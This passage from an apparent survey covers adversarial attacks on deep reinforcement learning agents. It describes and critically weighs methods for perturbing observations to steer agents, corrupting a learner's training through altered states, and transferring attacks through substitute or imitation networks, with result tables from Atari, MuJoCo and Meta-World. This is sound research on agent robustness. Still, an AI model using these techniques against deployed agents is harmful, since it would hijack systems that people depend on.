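Lin and colleagues also don't report how often an agent reaches the target without an attack. At a horizon of one step, this would happen often, because Pong's six actions have three distinct effects, so the agent's action has about a one in three chance of having the same effect as a random one. At longer horizons, much of the image matches the target even without an attack. For instance, the ball follows the same path until a paddle hits it.

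Random actions also tend to produce easy targets, because they mostly cancel out. If each action in Pong moved the paddle up or down by a fixed distance, or not at all, 40 random actions would typically leave it only about five moves from where it started. To cause a crash, an attacker has to steer the agent into a particular, probably unusual, state that it has learned to avoid, and the experiment doesn't test this.

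The cause of the failures in Seaquest and Chopper Command is also uncertain. Inaccurate predictions are a plausible explanation, but perturbations that failed to induce the planned actions would lower the success rate too. Lin and colleagues could have separated the two by executing the planned actions directly instead of inducing the victim to take them. If enemies do move at random, even repeating the original actions might not reproduce the target frame, so the attack would score lower because of randomness that no attack can control.

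*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) comes close to testing the planning half of a steering attack alone. The attacker learns to perturb the victim's actions, rather than its observations, so that the victim reaches a chosen goal. It needs a working copy of the victim and the environment but not the victim's weights, because it doesn't have to fool the victim's network.

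### Training a network to impose a different reward

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, replaced both the video model and the search with a network, $g_\theta$, that the attacker trains to output a perturbation from the real observation $x$. The victim then computes its Q-values from the altered observation, $Q_\phi(x+g_\theta(x))$.

They treated the two networks together as one DQN agent and trained it in the usual way on a reward the attacker chose, updating only $\theta$ and keeping the victim's weights $\phi$ frozen. The attacker needs the victim's weights, because the training signal has to pass back through the victim's network, and also needs the game to train in. Ilahi and colleagues class the attack as white-box because it requires complete information about both the agent and the environment.

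The victims were eight DQN agents playing Pong. Three were published OpenAI agents trained on 200 million frames. Tretschk and colleagues trained the other five on 80 million. The new reward was 1 point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's end of the court, whether or not the opponent returned it. Each victim played 40,000 frames from each of five random seeds.

Without an attack, the victims earned about 100 of these "center" points, because some of their ordinary shots happened to go down the middle. Under attack, they earned about as many as agents trained from scratch for the center reward. This is strong evidence of steering, because a perturbation that merely disrupted the victim would hardly raise its center score.

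The perturbations were larger than the stated epsilon of 0.0001 suggests. Tretschk and colleagues multiplied epsilon by the number of input values, 28,224, to get an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.82. That is about 17 times the budget that Huang and colleagues matched to an epsilon of 0.001. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the input, would change every value by about four brightness levels out of 255. Tretschk and colleagues describe the changes as visible but too faint to bother a human player.

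Tretschk and colleagues compared their attack, which uses a trained network, with a simpler one adapted from earlier work on policy induction (an attack during training). In the simpler attack, an agent trained for the center reward picks an action at each step, and FGSM computes a perturbation to make the victim take it. On the five agents they had trained themselves, FGSM induced the desired action 86 to 95 percent of the time and collected about as many center points as the trained network. On the OpenAI agents, it induced the action only 49 to 61 percent of the time and collected far fewer points.

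Tretschk and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI agents were more robust because of their longer training and different exploration schedule. This is possible, but both factors changed at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. FGSM is also a weak baseline here because it takes only one step. The trained network might have had a smaller advantage over a multi-step method.

### One precomputed mask per action

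*CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) describes an attack prepared almost entirely in advance. It is meant to make a victim follow any policy the attacker chooses, fast enough for real time and without writing to the agent's memory. Huang and colleagues altered all four stacked frames at once, including the three already in memory, but an attacker who controls only the incoming video can alter a frame only as it arrives.

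For each action $a$, the attacker computes a single mask $\delta_a$ which, when added to the newest frame, should make the victim take that action whatever the frame shows. The attacker collects 10,000 observations from the victim's games and looks for the mask that solves

$$\max_{\delta_a}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid o_t+\delta_a,\,o_{t-1},\,o_{t-2},\,o_{t-3})\big]-\alpha\|\delta_a\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_a\|_\infty<\epsilon .$$

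The first term makes the chosen action likely on average over the recorded frames, and the second keeps the mask small. The published formula adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which would reward larger masks and is presumably a misprint. During the game, the attacker runs its own policy on the real observation to select an action, then adds the corresponding mask to the frame without further optimization.

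Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN agents in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid to make them copy the policy of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that scored higher in all three games. A successful attack should therefore raise the victim's score, which is a fairly demanding test because there are far more ways to make an agent play worse than better. With large enough masks, the victim took the intended action more than 99 percent of the time, and its return rose to Rainbow's level.

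Consistent control required masks with an epsilon of at least 0.04, or about ten brightness levels, whereas Huang and colleagues could often halve an agent's return with an epsilon of 0.001. However, a mask need not change every pixel by the full epsilon. In one Space Invaders example with an epsilon of 0.03, the mask had an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.78, while an FGSM perturbation with the same epsilon would have had a norm of 2.52.

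The attack also worked on an untrained DQN with random weights, making it follow the attacker's Rainbow policy. All the skill came from that policy, and the network only translated masks into actions. An attacker can steer a trained agent in the same way, even if the agent has no ability useful for the attacker's goal, as long as the attacker can choose nearly every action.

Hussenot and colleagues' studies gave conflicting results on whether an untrained network is easier to control. In *CopyCAT*, they concluded that an untrained network is easier to control because even FGSM could make it follow Rainbow. In their earlier study, which computed a new perturbation for every frame, the attack needed an epsilon of about 5 on the 255-level scale to raise the untrained network to Rainbow's score, but only about 1.5 to bring a trained DQN close to it. This may be partly because a trained agent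 still plays sensibly at the steps where the attack fails, so it can score highly even under incomplete control.

### Learning the goal from preferences or demonstrations

For some goals, the attacker has neither a reward function nor a policy to copy. It is hard to write a formula for "drive as if lost," for example, although most people would recognize it. RAT, which Bai and colleagues introduced in December 2024, learns the desired behavior from human preferences. In the usual form of preference learning, a person compares two short clips of behavior and picks the better one. A network then learns a reward $R$ such that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

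$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards of the two clips. If clip 1 earns 1 more than clip 2, the predicted probability is 73 percent.

Bai and colleagues tested RAT on continuous control tasks. Yamabe and colleagues object that RAT needs the victim's weights and a lot of computation, because it runs three separate optimization procedures.

Their own method, the behavior imitation attack, learns from demonstrations instead and doesn't need the weights. They presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. A trained attacker looks at the true state $s$ and shows the victim a false state $\hat s$. From the attacker's side, the victim is just part of the environment: the attacker "acts" by choosing $\hat s$, and some next state $s'$ follows with probability

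$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker in this environment by trial and error, without computing any gradient through the victim.

The reward comes from a third network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the attacked victim's behavior from the demonstrations. The attacker receives $-\log D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a given state and action came from the victim. If $D$ is 0.9, the reward is about 0.11. If the victim's behavior resembles the demonstrations so closely that the discriminator cannot distinguish them, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.69.

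In the black-box version, the attacker sees the victim's observations and actions. In the "no-box" version, it sees only the observations, so the discriminator uses the change from one state to the next. The name is a little misleading, because the attacker still has to train against the running victim and watch how it responds to false observations.

### Results on opposing robot tasks

Yamabe and colleagues tested the attack on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, using five pairs of opposite tasks. If the victim had learned to open a window, for example, the attacker tried to make it close the window. The attacker could shift each observed quantity by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The attacker learned from 20 demonstrations, though four worked almost as well.

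The table gives the average reward that the victim earned on the attacker's task over 50 episodes. The "target policy" is an agent trained for that task. At each step, targeted PGD uses the target policy and the victim's weights to search for the perturbation that brings the victim's action closest to the target policy's. The "reward-trained" attacker has no access to the victim's weights and is trained by reinforcement learning on the reward for the attacker's task.

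| Attacker's task | Target policy | Random noise | Targeted PGD | Reward-trained | Imitation (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 4,505 | 3,962 |
| Open window | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 506 | 566 |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 1,069 | 2,891 | 4,658 | 4,760 |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 841 | 953 | 1,499 | 1,556 |
| Close faucet | 4,754 | 897 | 1,092 | 3,409 | 3,316 |
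| Open faucet | 4,544 | 1,372 | 2,541 | 1,448 | 3,031 |
| Press handle | 4,546 | 1,865 | 1,994 | 4,625 | 4,631 |
| Pull handle | 4,442 | 1,426 | 2,198 | 3,617 | 4,268 |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 589 | 640 | 1,937 | 2,043 |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 391 | 531 | 3,421 | 3,336 |

The imitation attack roughly matched or beat the reward-trained attacker on most tasks, although it learned only from examples. The no-box version did nearly as well, with averages at most about 10 percent lower. This small gap may depend on the simulator. Yamabe and colleagues point out that state changes in these tasks are deterministic, so the attacker loses little by not seeing the actions.

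Meta-World gives partial credit, so rewards can overstate how often an attack succeeds. Random noise alone produced 41 percent of the target policy's reward for pressing a handle, so an attack that produces a third of the reward for opening a drawer may rarely get the drawer open. Yamabe and colleagues also measured how often the victim completed the attacker's task, and those rates followed the same pattern as the rewards.

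No attack made much progress on opening the window or the drawer, and none came close to the target policy at locking the door. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the victim's usual states and actions and those the attacker wants. Under the imitation attack, an agent trained to open drawers earned 98 percent of the target policy's reward for closing one, but an agent trained to close drawers earned only 33 percent for opening one. Pushing a drawer shut probably takes less precision than getting hold of its handle. With a limited attack budget, the victim's existing skills seem to matter, unlike in the experiment with the random Atari network.

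### What each attacker must have

The attacks differ most in what they demand from the attacker.

| Attack | What defines the goal | Access to the victim | Use of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enchanting attack | A picture of the target state | Weights | Recordings, to train a video model |
| Tretschk and colleagues | A reward function | Weights | The game itself, for training |
| CopyCAT | A policy to imitate | Weights | Recordings of the victim's observations |
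| RAT | Preference labels | Weights | The task itself, for training |
| Behavior imitation attack | Demonstrations | Observations, with or without actions | The running victim, for training |

CopyCAT appears to need few resources in this table because the table leaves out the work of obtaining a policy to imitate. If no such policy exists, the attacker has to train one, which for an Atari game can take as much play as training the victim did. Demonstrations should be easier to get. Yamabe and colleagues argue that an attacker can perform the behavior a few times, but the demonstrations in their experiments came from fully trained agents. Human demonstrations would be less consistent, and it isn't clear how much worse the attack would do with them.

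The enchanting attack is the easiest to redirect. Its video model doesn't depend on the target, so the attacker can choose a new target at any moment by supplying a different picture. CopyCAT can also reuse its masks for any policy. The network that Tretschk and colleagues trained works for only one reward and one victim, so the attacker has to retrain it if either changes.

### Inducing one action and reaching a distant state

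In these experiments, the evidence that an attacker can make an agent take a single action is much stronger than the evidence that it can steer the agent to a distant state.

An attacker who has an Atari agent's weights can make it take almost any action at almost any step. CopyCAT did this more than 99 percent of the time with fixed masks. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin write in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* that close to any Space Invaders frame, there should be altered frames that lead to each of the other actions. "Almost any frame" would be more accurate, since their own figure for an untrained network was just over 90 percent of actions. Image classifiers have the same vulnerability. In *CopyCAT*, a mask computed from only 80 photographs made a classifier label 88 percent of new photographs as a tiger shark.

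Single-step methods are much less precise. Hussenot and colleagues found that targeted FGSM induced the chosen action at most about 75 percent of the time in Space Invaders. A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because it has to make one particular action rank highest, rather than any action other than the agent's preferred one.

The claim is also weaker for agents that observe a short list of numbers. In Meta-World, Yamabe and colleagues found that targeted PGD often could not bring the victim's action close to the desired one, even with access to the victim's weights. PA-AD, a trained attacker that also relies on targeted perturbations, did worse than the reward-trained attacker on eight of the ten tasks, despite having more access to the victim. The linear model in the first section predicts this kind of difference, because an attacker has more influence when it can change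 more inputs. By contrast, attackers that learn to output false observations do worse on images, where they must choose thousands of numbers.

An attacker who can control nearly every single action may still fail to produce the intended behavior. Hussenot and colleagues found that an 85 percent success rate was not enough for the victim to reach Rainbow's return. If failures were independent, an attacker at that rate would get 20 actions in a row right only 4 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent at a 95 percent success rate and 82 percent at 99 percent.

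How much an attack's failures matter depends on the task. In Pong, FGSM succeeded 86 to 95 percent of the time on some of Tretschk and colleagues' agents. That was enough for the attacked agents to collect about as many center points as agents trained to do so, probably because most moments in Pong are unimportant. But failures are unlikely to be independent. An attack should fail most often when the victim strongly prefers another action, and those moments may decide the outcome. Average success rates can't show whether this happens, and none of these studies reports success separately for critical steps.

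The enchanting test is the only direct evidence here on steering an agent to a distant state, and it used random targets, an uncertain measure and horizons of a few seconds. CopyCAT and the center-reward attack kept control for much longer, but they didn't have to plan a route in advance. The attacker's network made a new choice at every step based on the true state, so it could correct earlier mistakes. These results suggest that an attacker who can induce nearly every action can steer the victim to any state a good policy could reach, provided the attacker has that policy or a model accurate enough to plan with.

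Replacing the video model with a copy of the emulator would test how much of the enchanting attack's difficulty comes from prediction. The attacker would then know where each sequence of actions leads, at least in a deterministic game. If the success rate in Seaquest stayed low, the cause would be the perturbations or the search. If it rose to match the rates in the other games, the main limit would be the attacker's knowledge of the environment, and the victim's network would offer little protection.

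## Experiments on attacks that transfer between agents

Most of the attacks described so far require the victim's weights. An attacker who lacks them can use a substitute agent instead:

1. Train an agent on the same task, or train a network to imitate the victim.
2. At each step, compute a perturbation that misleads this substitute, for instance with FGSM.
3. Add the same perturbation to the victim's observation.

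The attack works if the perturbation transfers, so that a change computed to mislead the substitute also misleads the victim. The linear model from the first section suggests that the two networks need not be very alike. Suppose all the weights have the same magnitude $m$, and the substitute's weight has the same sign as the victim's for a fraction $p$ of the $n$ inputs. The perturbation then shifts the victim's score by

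$$\epsilon m n\,(2p-1).$$

If $p$ is 0.55, barely better than chance, the attacker gets a tenth of the white-box effect. For an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs, this reduced effect is about 17 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. For a hopper with 11 or 12 inputs, depending on the version of the task, it is about a third of the effect of noise. Transfer should therefore be much easier against agents that receive images, unless the two networks agree closely.

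### Two networks trained on the same memory

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tested transfer on a Python version of Pong with three actions and frames of 80 by 80 pixels. At intervals during a DQN's training, they drew 100 observations from its replay memory, the store of past steps it learns from. They perturbed these observations with FGSM and JSMA to make the network choose a random action other than its preferred one. They also trained a second DQN of similar design on the same memory, starting from different random weights. More than 70 percent of the perturbations computed for the first network also affected the second.

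The shared memory favors transfer because both networks learned from the same games. A real attacker would rarely have the victim's training data. The sample is also small, so 70 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 60 to 78 percent. Behzadan and Munir do not compare the attack with random noise, which might also have changed some of the second network's choices.

It's also unclear what "affected" means here. Researchers use different criteria for a successful transfer: the victim takes a different action, it takes the action the attacker intended, or its return falls. In a game with three actions, a perturbation that switched the victim to one of the other two at random would produce the intended action only half the time. Even the intended action may not lower the return if the ball is far away. The 70 percent figure seems to count changed actions, so it doesn't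 measure how much return the second network would have lost.

### Corrupting a victim that is still learning

Behzadan and Munir used transfer to build a training-time attack, which they called policy induction. The attacker wants the victim to learn a policy the attacker has chosen, in this case one that loses at Pong. The attacker knows the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the victim updates its target network, but not the victim's weights or exact design.

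The target network is an older copy of the DQN that supplies the values the DQN learns to predict. After each step, the DQN adjusts its estimate for the action it took toward

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\hat Q$ is the target network. An attacker who alters $s'$ can change which action looks best there, and so change what the victim learns.

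Before the victim starts training, the attacker trains its own DQN with the rewards reversed, to get a policy that loses on purpose. It also creates a replica of the victim with random weights. It then repeats these steps while the victim trains:

1. Record the victim's state, action and reward, and the next state.
2. Find the action that the losing policy would take in the next state.
3. Use JSMA on the replica to find a perturbation that makes this action look best.
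4. Train the replica on the altered data, so that it keeps pace with the victim.
5. Show the victim the altered state.

The victim's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed DQN, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. But the attacker altered the observations throughout, so the result doesn't show whether the victim learned a losing policy or the perturbations simply misled it at every step, as in a test-time attack. Testing the victim on clean frames afterward would have distinguished the two, but Behzadan and Munir don't report doing so.

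The victim was also a weak player. After about 16 hours of undisturbed training, this DQN won only 51 percent of its games against a simple scripted opponent. It passed 80 percent after two weeks. An attack might work less well on an agent with stronger preferences among actions.

### A different seed or a different algorithm

Huang and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between the agents from their white-box experiment. They computed FGSM perturbations on the victim itself, on another agent trained with the same algorithm from a different random seed, and on an agent trained with a different algorithm, trying every available pairing. Perturbations computed on the victim's own network did the most damage, followed by those from the same algorithm with another seed, and then those from a different algorithm. In most games, even perturbations from a different algorithm significantly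 lowered the victim's return, especially at larger perturbation budgets.

This is better evidence of transfer than the shared-memory test, because each agent had gathered its own experience and Huang and colleagues measured return directly. However, all their agents had the same network design, so even the attacker who didn't know the algorithm had the same architecture as its target. Huang and colleagues used at most three agents per algorithm and game, so they had no more than six pairings for each test of transfer to another seed, and none for A3C on Seaquest.

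The $\ell_1$ attacks were an exception to the ranking. In most games, perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as those computed on the victim itself. This is probably because an $\ell_1$ attack can draw a visible object, such as the false ball in Pong. Any agent that plays Pong has to follow the ball, so a false one should mislead it. The effect of an $\ell_\infty$ attack depends more on the particular agent's weights.

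In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who doesn't know the victim's algorithm. The attacker first trains a classifier to identify the algorithm from the victim's sequence of actions, then uses imitation learning to copy the victim with an agent of the same kind. They tested transfer in Pong with five algorithms, using 1,000 FGSM perturbations per substitute. Attacks succeeded more often when the substitute used the victim's algorithm.

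They attribute this to similar gradients in agents trained with the same algorithm. But the substitute with the matching algorithm was a copy of the victim, while the others were trained from scratch, so the copying could explain the difference instead. Their CartPole results make this plausible, because the copies there behaved much like the victim, whereas agents trained from scratch with the victim's algorithm often behaved quite differently. The budget was also large, since an epsilon of 0.15 is about 38 brightness levels out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1.

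### Substitutes built from recorded play

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, measured how much of the victim's play an attacker needs to record. They attacked DQN, A2C and PPO agents on CartPole by training substitute agents with deep Q-learning from demonstrations. The substitute first trains on the recordings, with a penalty unless the recorded action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by a margin of 0.8. It then practices in its own copy of the environment, so this attacker needs the simulator as well as the recordings.

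The table shows how many of the victim's actions changed in a 500-step episode under FGSM perturbations that had already fooled the substitute.

| Recorded steps | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |

Five thousand steps, or only ten full episodes, were enough to change about a third of each victim's actions. CartPole has two actions, so every changed action is the one the attacker intended. The experiment didn't measure how much return the victims lost, and we can learn little from it about image-based agents, since a CartPole observation has only four numbers.

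In the same study, Behzadan and Hsu trained an attacker to choose when to force the worst action according to the substitute's Q-values. The attacker ruined episodes with 6 to 11 forced actions on average. This result assumes that every perturbation succeeds, which is doubtful for the poorer substitutes. For example, against the DQN agent, the attacker that had recorded 1,000 steps needed about 11 forced actions, but only about 3 perturbations per episode transferred.

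### Attackers who cannot play the game

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the simulator. Their attacker can alter the frames that reach the victim and eavesdrop on some of the other signals, but it can't play the game. It trains one of three networks, depending on what it can observe:

- A "psychic" needs only the frames, and learns to predict the next one.
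- An "assessor" also needs the rewards, and learns to predict the discounted reward still to come.
- An "imitator" needs the frames and actions, and learns to predict the victim's next action.

FGSM works on all three networks, although the psychic and the assessor don't choose actions. The attacker treats the network's own output as the correct answer and looks for the perturbation that moves the output furthest from it. When the network predicts a quantity, the loss starts at exactly zero, so the attacker adds a small constant to the answer to get a usable gradient.

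Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Ordinary agents did badly even under small random noise, so the researchers trained the agents they attacked with noise added. Any damage was then much more likely to come from the direction of the perturbation than from the mere presence of one.

In all four games, perturbations from the imitator lowered the victim's return about as much as those from a surrogate agent trained in the victim's own environment, even though the imitator and the victim had different network designs. The assessor generally needed a larger budget to do the same damage. The psychic was usually weaker still, but roughly matched the imitator in Breakout. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest this is because the next frame in Breakout follows exactly from the current frame and the agent's action, so predicting it requires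 learning how the agent moves.

These attackers needed little access, but they had to watch a lot of play. Inkawhich and colleagues collected 100,000 steps at a time, trained on them for 30 passes in batches of 64, and continued for 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration is one batch, they recorded about 5.3 million steps, or roughly four days of continuous play.

An iterative version of FGSM transferred no better than the one-step version, perhaps because the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute. The attacker could also time its attacks without a surrogate agent by predicting the next frame for each possible action, valuing each frame with the assessor, and attacking when the values differed widely. This worked markedly better than attacking at random moments, but not as well as applying Lin and colleagues' rule to a surrogate's preferences.

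### More changed actions without much more damage

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) got a less favorable result for the attacker in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*. Their attacker also records the victim's play, but doesn't know the victim's algorithm or design and can't access the training environment. It trains a network on 500 episodes to predict the victim's next action, or next ten actions, from past frames and actions. For DQN victims, the network predicted the next action correctly 93 percent of the time on CartPole, 86 percent on Space Invaders and 97 percent on Pong.

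On CartPole, FGSM and PGD perturbations computed on this network changed the victim's action more often than Gaussian noise of the same $\ell_2$ norm. But in all three games, they reduced the return barely more than the noise did.

The perturbation budgets may explain part of this. An $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, but the Space Invaders agent required at least 4.0. Spread evenly over one 84 by 84 frame, these are changes of about 2 and 12 brightness levels per pixel. Zhao and colleagues also did not train their victims with noise. If noise alone makes an agent fail, a better-aimed perturbation can do little further damage. Inkawhich and colleagues avoided this problem by training their victims with noise.

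Zhao and colleagues also noticed that their attacks became less effective over the course of an episode. They suggest that the perturbations push the victim into situations the imitating network has never seen, where the network no longer predicts the victim well. High accuracy on ordinary play can therefore overstate how useful an imitating network will be during an attack.

They concluded that random noise should be the baseline for all such attacks. Their broader suggestion that earlier attacks also barely beat noise is less convincing, since Kos and Song's Pong agent had withstood noise about twelve times the size of a successful FGSM perturbation. But Kos and Song's attack used the victim's weights, so the two results are compatible if attacks lose much of their advantage over noise when they are transferred from a poor substitute for the victim.

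### Learning from the victim's responses to the attack

An attacker who can test altered observations on the victim doesn't need to rely on transfer from a substitute policy. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on agents that act on images. The attacker submits perturbed images to the victim, observes the actions and rewards, and learns which perturbations lead to low returns.

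The attacker trains a "shadow" critic to estimate the victim's return from a perturbed image and the action the victim takes in response. A second network, the generator, learns to output perturbations that lower this estimate. Because the critic receives the perturbed image as an input, the attacker can train the generator with the critic's gradient and doesn't need the victim's. A third network penalizes perturbations that look unnatural. The attacker also trains a model of the environment and uses it to simulate further play, which reduces the number of real steps needed.

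The critic has to be trained on the victim under attack. When Huang, Jin and colleagues trained it on clean images instead, the victim's return on a simulated walking task rose from 36 to 118, compared with 944 without an attack. This fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation of why copies built only from ordinary play are inadequate.

On five MuJoCo tasks played from images, SEBA reduced returns from between 718 and 944 to 36 or less. The perturbations changed no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels. Training took 160,000 environment steps and 800,000 queries to the victim, but the finished generator needed no further queries. The table shows the results for Rainbow agents on Atari. OPTIMAL, another black-box attack, trains its attacker by reinforcement learning.

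| Game | No attack | Critic | MAD | PA-AD | OPTIMAL | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 24 | 21 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| Pong | 21 | 14 | 15 | −21 | 18 | 3 |
| Alien | 8,858 | 3,911 | 3,364 | 443 | 7,400 | 982 |

SEBA did much more damage than OPTIMAL, using 80,000 environment steps instead of 2 million. PA-AD did the most damage, but it is a white-box attack. The weak results for MAD and the critic attack are surprising, because both also use the victim's weights. The Pong agent still won comfortably when the attack budget was about 30 times the one that often halved returns in the 2017 white-box tests. Rainbow may be harder to attack than the 2017 agents, or the baselines may be poorly tuned, so SEBA's advantage over them is weak evidence that it is a better attack.

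Huang, Jin and colleagues also tested targeted control, though only on the MuJoCo tasks. They tried to push one chosen component of the victim's action into an interval covering a tenth of its range. SEBA succeeded on 91 to 99 percent of steps, compared with 37 to 77 percent for PGD and 53 to 85 percent for the critic attack. This test directly measures control over the intended action, but the attacker controlled only one motor and left the others unconstrained, so a high rate doesn't show that the attacker could make the robot perform a chosen movement.

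### One perturbation for many states and games

All of these attackers compute a new perturbation for each observation. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether a perturbation computed from one state also works on others. The victims were double DQN agents on six Atari games. Korkmaz computed a perturbation for one random state, fixed its $\ell_2$ norm, and added it to every observation in a different episode. In another test, the perturbation came from a different game.

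Korkmaz chose the norm so that Gaussian noise of the same size did little harm, and measured the damage as

$$\text{impact}=\frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\text{worst}}},$$

where the worst score is what the agent gets by taking the worst possible action in every state. An impact of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the agent did as badly as it could. The table shows average impacts over ten episodes. The perturbations come from an elastic-net attack, a relative of the Carlini-Wagner method that changes fewer pixels.

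| Perturbation | Bank Heist | Road Runner | James Bond | Crazy Climber | Time Pilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New one for each state | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| From one state, same game | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| From one state, another game | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

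A perturbation from another game did far more damage than noise in every case, and in James Bond it did more damage than a perturbation from the same game. But the results depended heavily on the attack method. With the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, the impact across games was 0.92 in Road Runner, 0.97 in Pong and 0.30 in James Bond, but below 0.04 in the other three. Sparser perturbations transferred better here, as they did in Huang and colleagues' $\ell_1$ results.

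A linear policy shows how one perturbation can work in many states. Suppose the agent gives each action $a$ the score $w_a\cdot s$ and takes the action with the highest score. Adding $\epsilon w_b$ to the observation $s$ raises the score of action $b$ by $\epsilon\|w_b\|^2$. It changes the score of any other action $a$ by $\epsilon\, w_a\cdot w_b$, which is smaller as long as the weight vectors are not too similar. Neither change depends on $s$, so the same perturbation favors $b$ in every state. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly treats the 2021 result as evidence that trained policies have an approximately linear structure.

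The actions Korkmaz recorded partly fit this pattern. In Crazy Climber, 71 percent of the changed actions became the same action, and the agent got stuck. The share was 35 percent in James Bond and only 19 percent in Time Pilot.

This also explains the odd result in James Bond, where a single fixed perturbation did much more damage than a new one for each state. The fixed perturbation repeatedly pushed the agent toward an action that kept it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The new perturbations also changed the agent's actions, but they pushed it toward different ones from one state to the next.

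Perturbations from ordinary agents also worked on three agents that Korkmaz had trained with SA-DDQN, a method meant to make agents resist attack. The impact was between 0.40 and 1.00 within a game and between 0.24 and 0.66 across games.

Trained attackers transfer less well. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), attackers trained on one Atari game lost up to 90 percent of their effectiveness on another. The two results are compatible, since a strategy learned for one game may be useless in another even if the agents share some weaknesses.

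### DQN variants and continuous control

The evidence on transfer between variants of DQN is thin. Korkmaz computed perturbations on a double DQN with prioritized replay, which trains more often on surprising steps, and a dueling network, which estimates the value of the state separately from the advantage of each action. Korkmaz then attacked double DQN agents with neither addition, either one, or both. Perturbations from the same game had an impact of 1.0 on all four variants, and those from another game had an impact of 0.966 to 0.995. But the only victim game was Pong, where the impact was always so close to the maximum that differences between the variants could hardly show up.

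The closest test of transfer from DQN to Rainbow comes from Zhao and colleagues, who built an imitating network from a DQN's play and used it to attack Rainbow and A2C agents on Pong and Space Invaders. They perturbed one frame to change an action several steps later, and the attack worked better on A2C than on Rainbow. But a later action can easily change just because the game has taken a different course, so this test can't show how much control the attacker had or how much return the victim lost. SEBA lowers Rainbow's return, but it learns from Rainbow's own responses. None of these studies reports how far Rainbow's return falls under perturbations computed on a plain DQN. The 2026 black-box tests by He and colleagues don't include Rainbow.

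Tests in continuous control are also scarce. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers black-box attacks on DDPG agents in HalfCheetah and Hopper, using FGSM perturbations from surrogates with the same network structure as the victim and with a different one. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) includes PPO agents on Walker2d and Humanoid, but its attacker can copy the victim's policy exactly, so the result doesn't measure transfer between different agents.

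The 2026 benchmark *ARB4WM* tests transfer more clearly, using four agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The agents had to move a two-jointed arm to a target, using images. Perturbations computed on one agent reduced the others' return by about 55 to 77 percent of the maximum score, averaged over perturbation budgets up to 0.16. The size of the drop depended strongly on which agent supplied the perturbations. One agent's perturbations caused drops of 76 to 77 percent in all three others, whereas another's caused drops of 55 to 56 percent.

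These figures somewhat overstate the effect of transfer. They count any shortfall from the maximum score, including points an agent would miss without an attack. Random noise would also cause part of the damage. Across the benchmark's ten tasks of this kind, noise alone reduced the agents' performance by 18 to 40 percent. Because the figures come from only one task, we can't tell whether the same agent would supply the best perturbations on other tasks.

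The linear model predicts weak transfer between agents that receive a short list of numbers, unless their networks are very similar. An attacker may do better by transferring knowledge of the task instead of a particular perturbation. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), attacks built from another agent's demonstrations typically caused about as many safety violations as those built from the victim's own.

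### Why perturbations transfer

Shared training data helps attacks transfer between agents, but it isn't necessary. Behzadan and Hsu's substitute models fooled the victim more often when trained on more of its recorded play. Attacks also transferred between Huang and colleagues' agents, which each learned from their own games, and Korkmaz's perturbations even worked between games that look entirely different.

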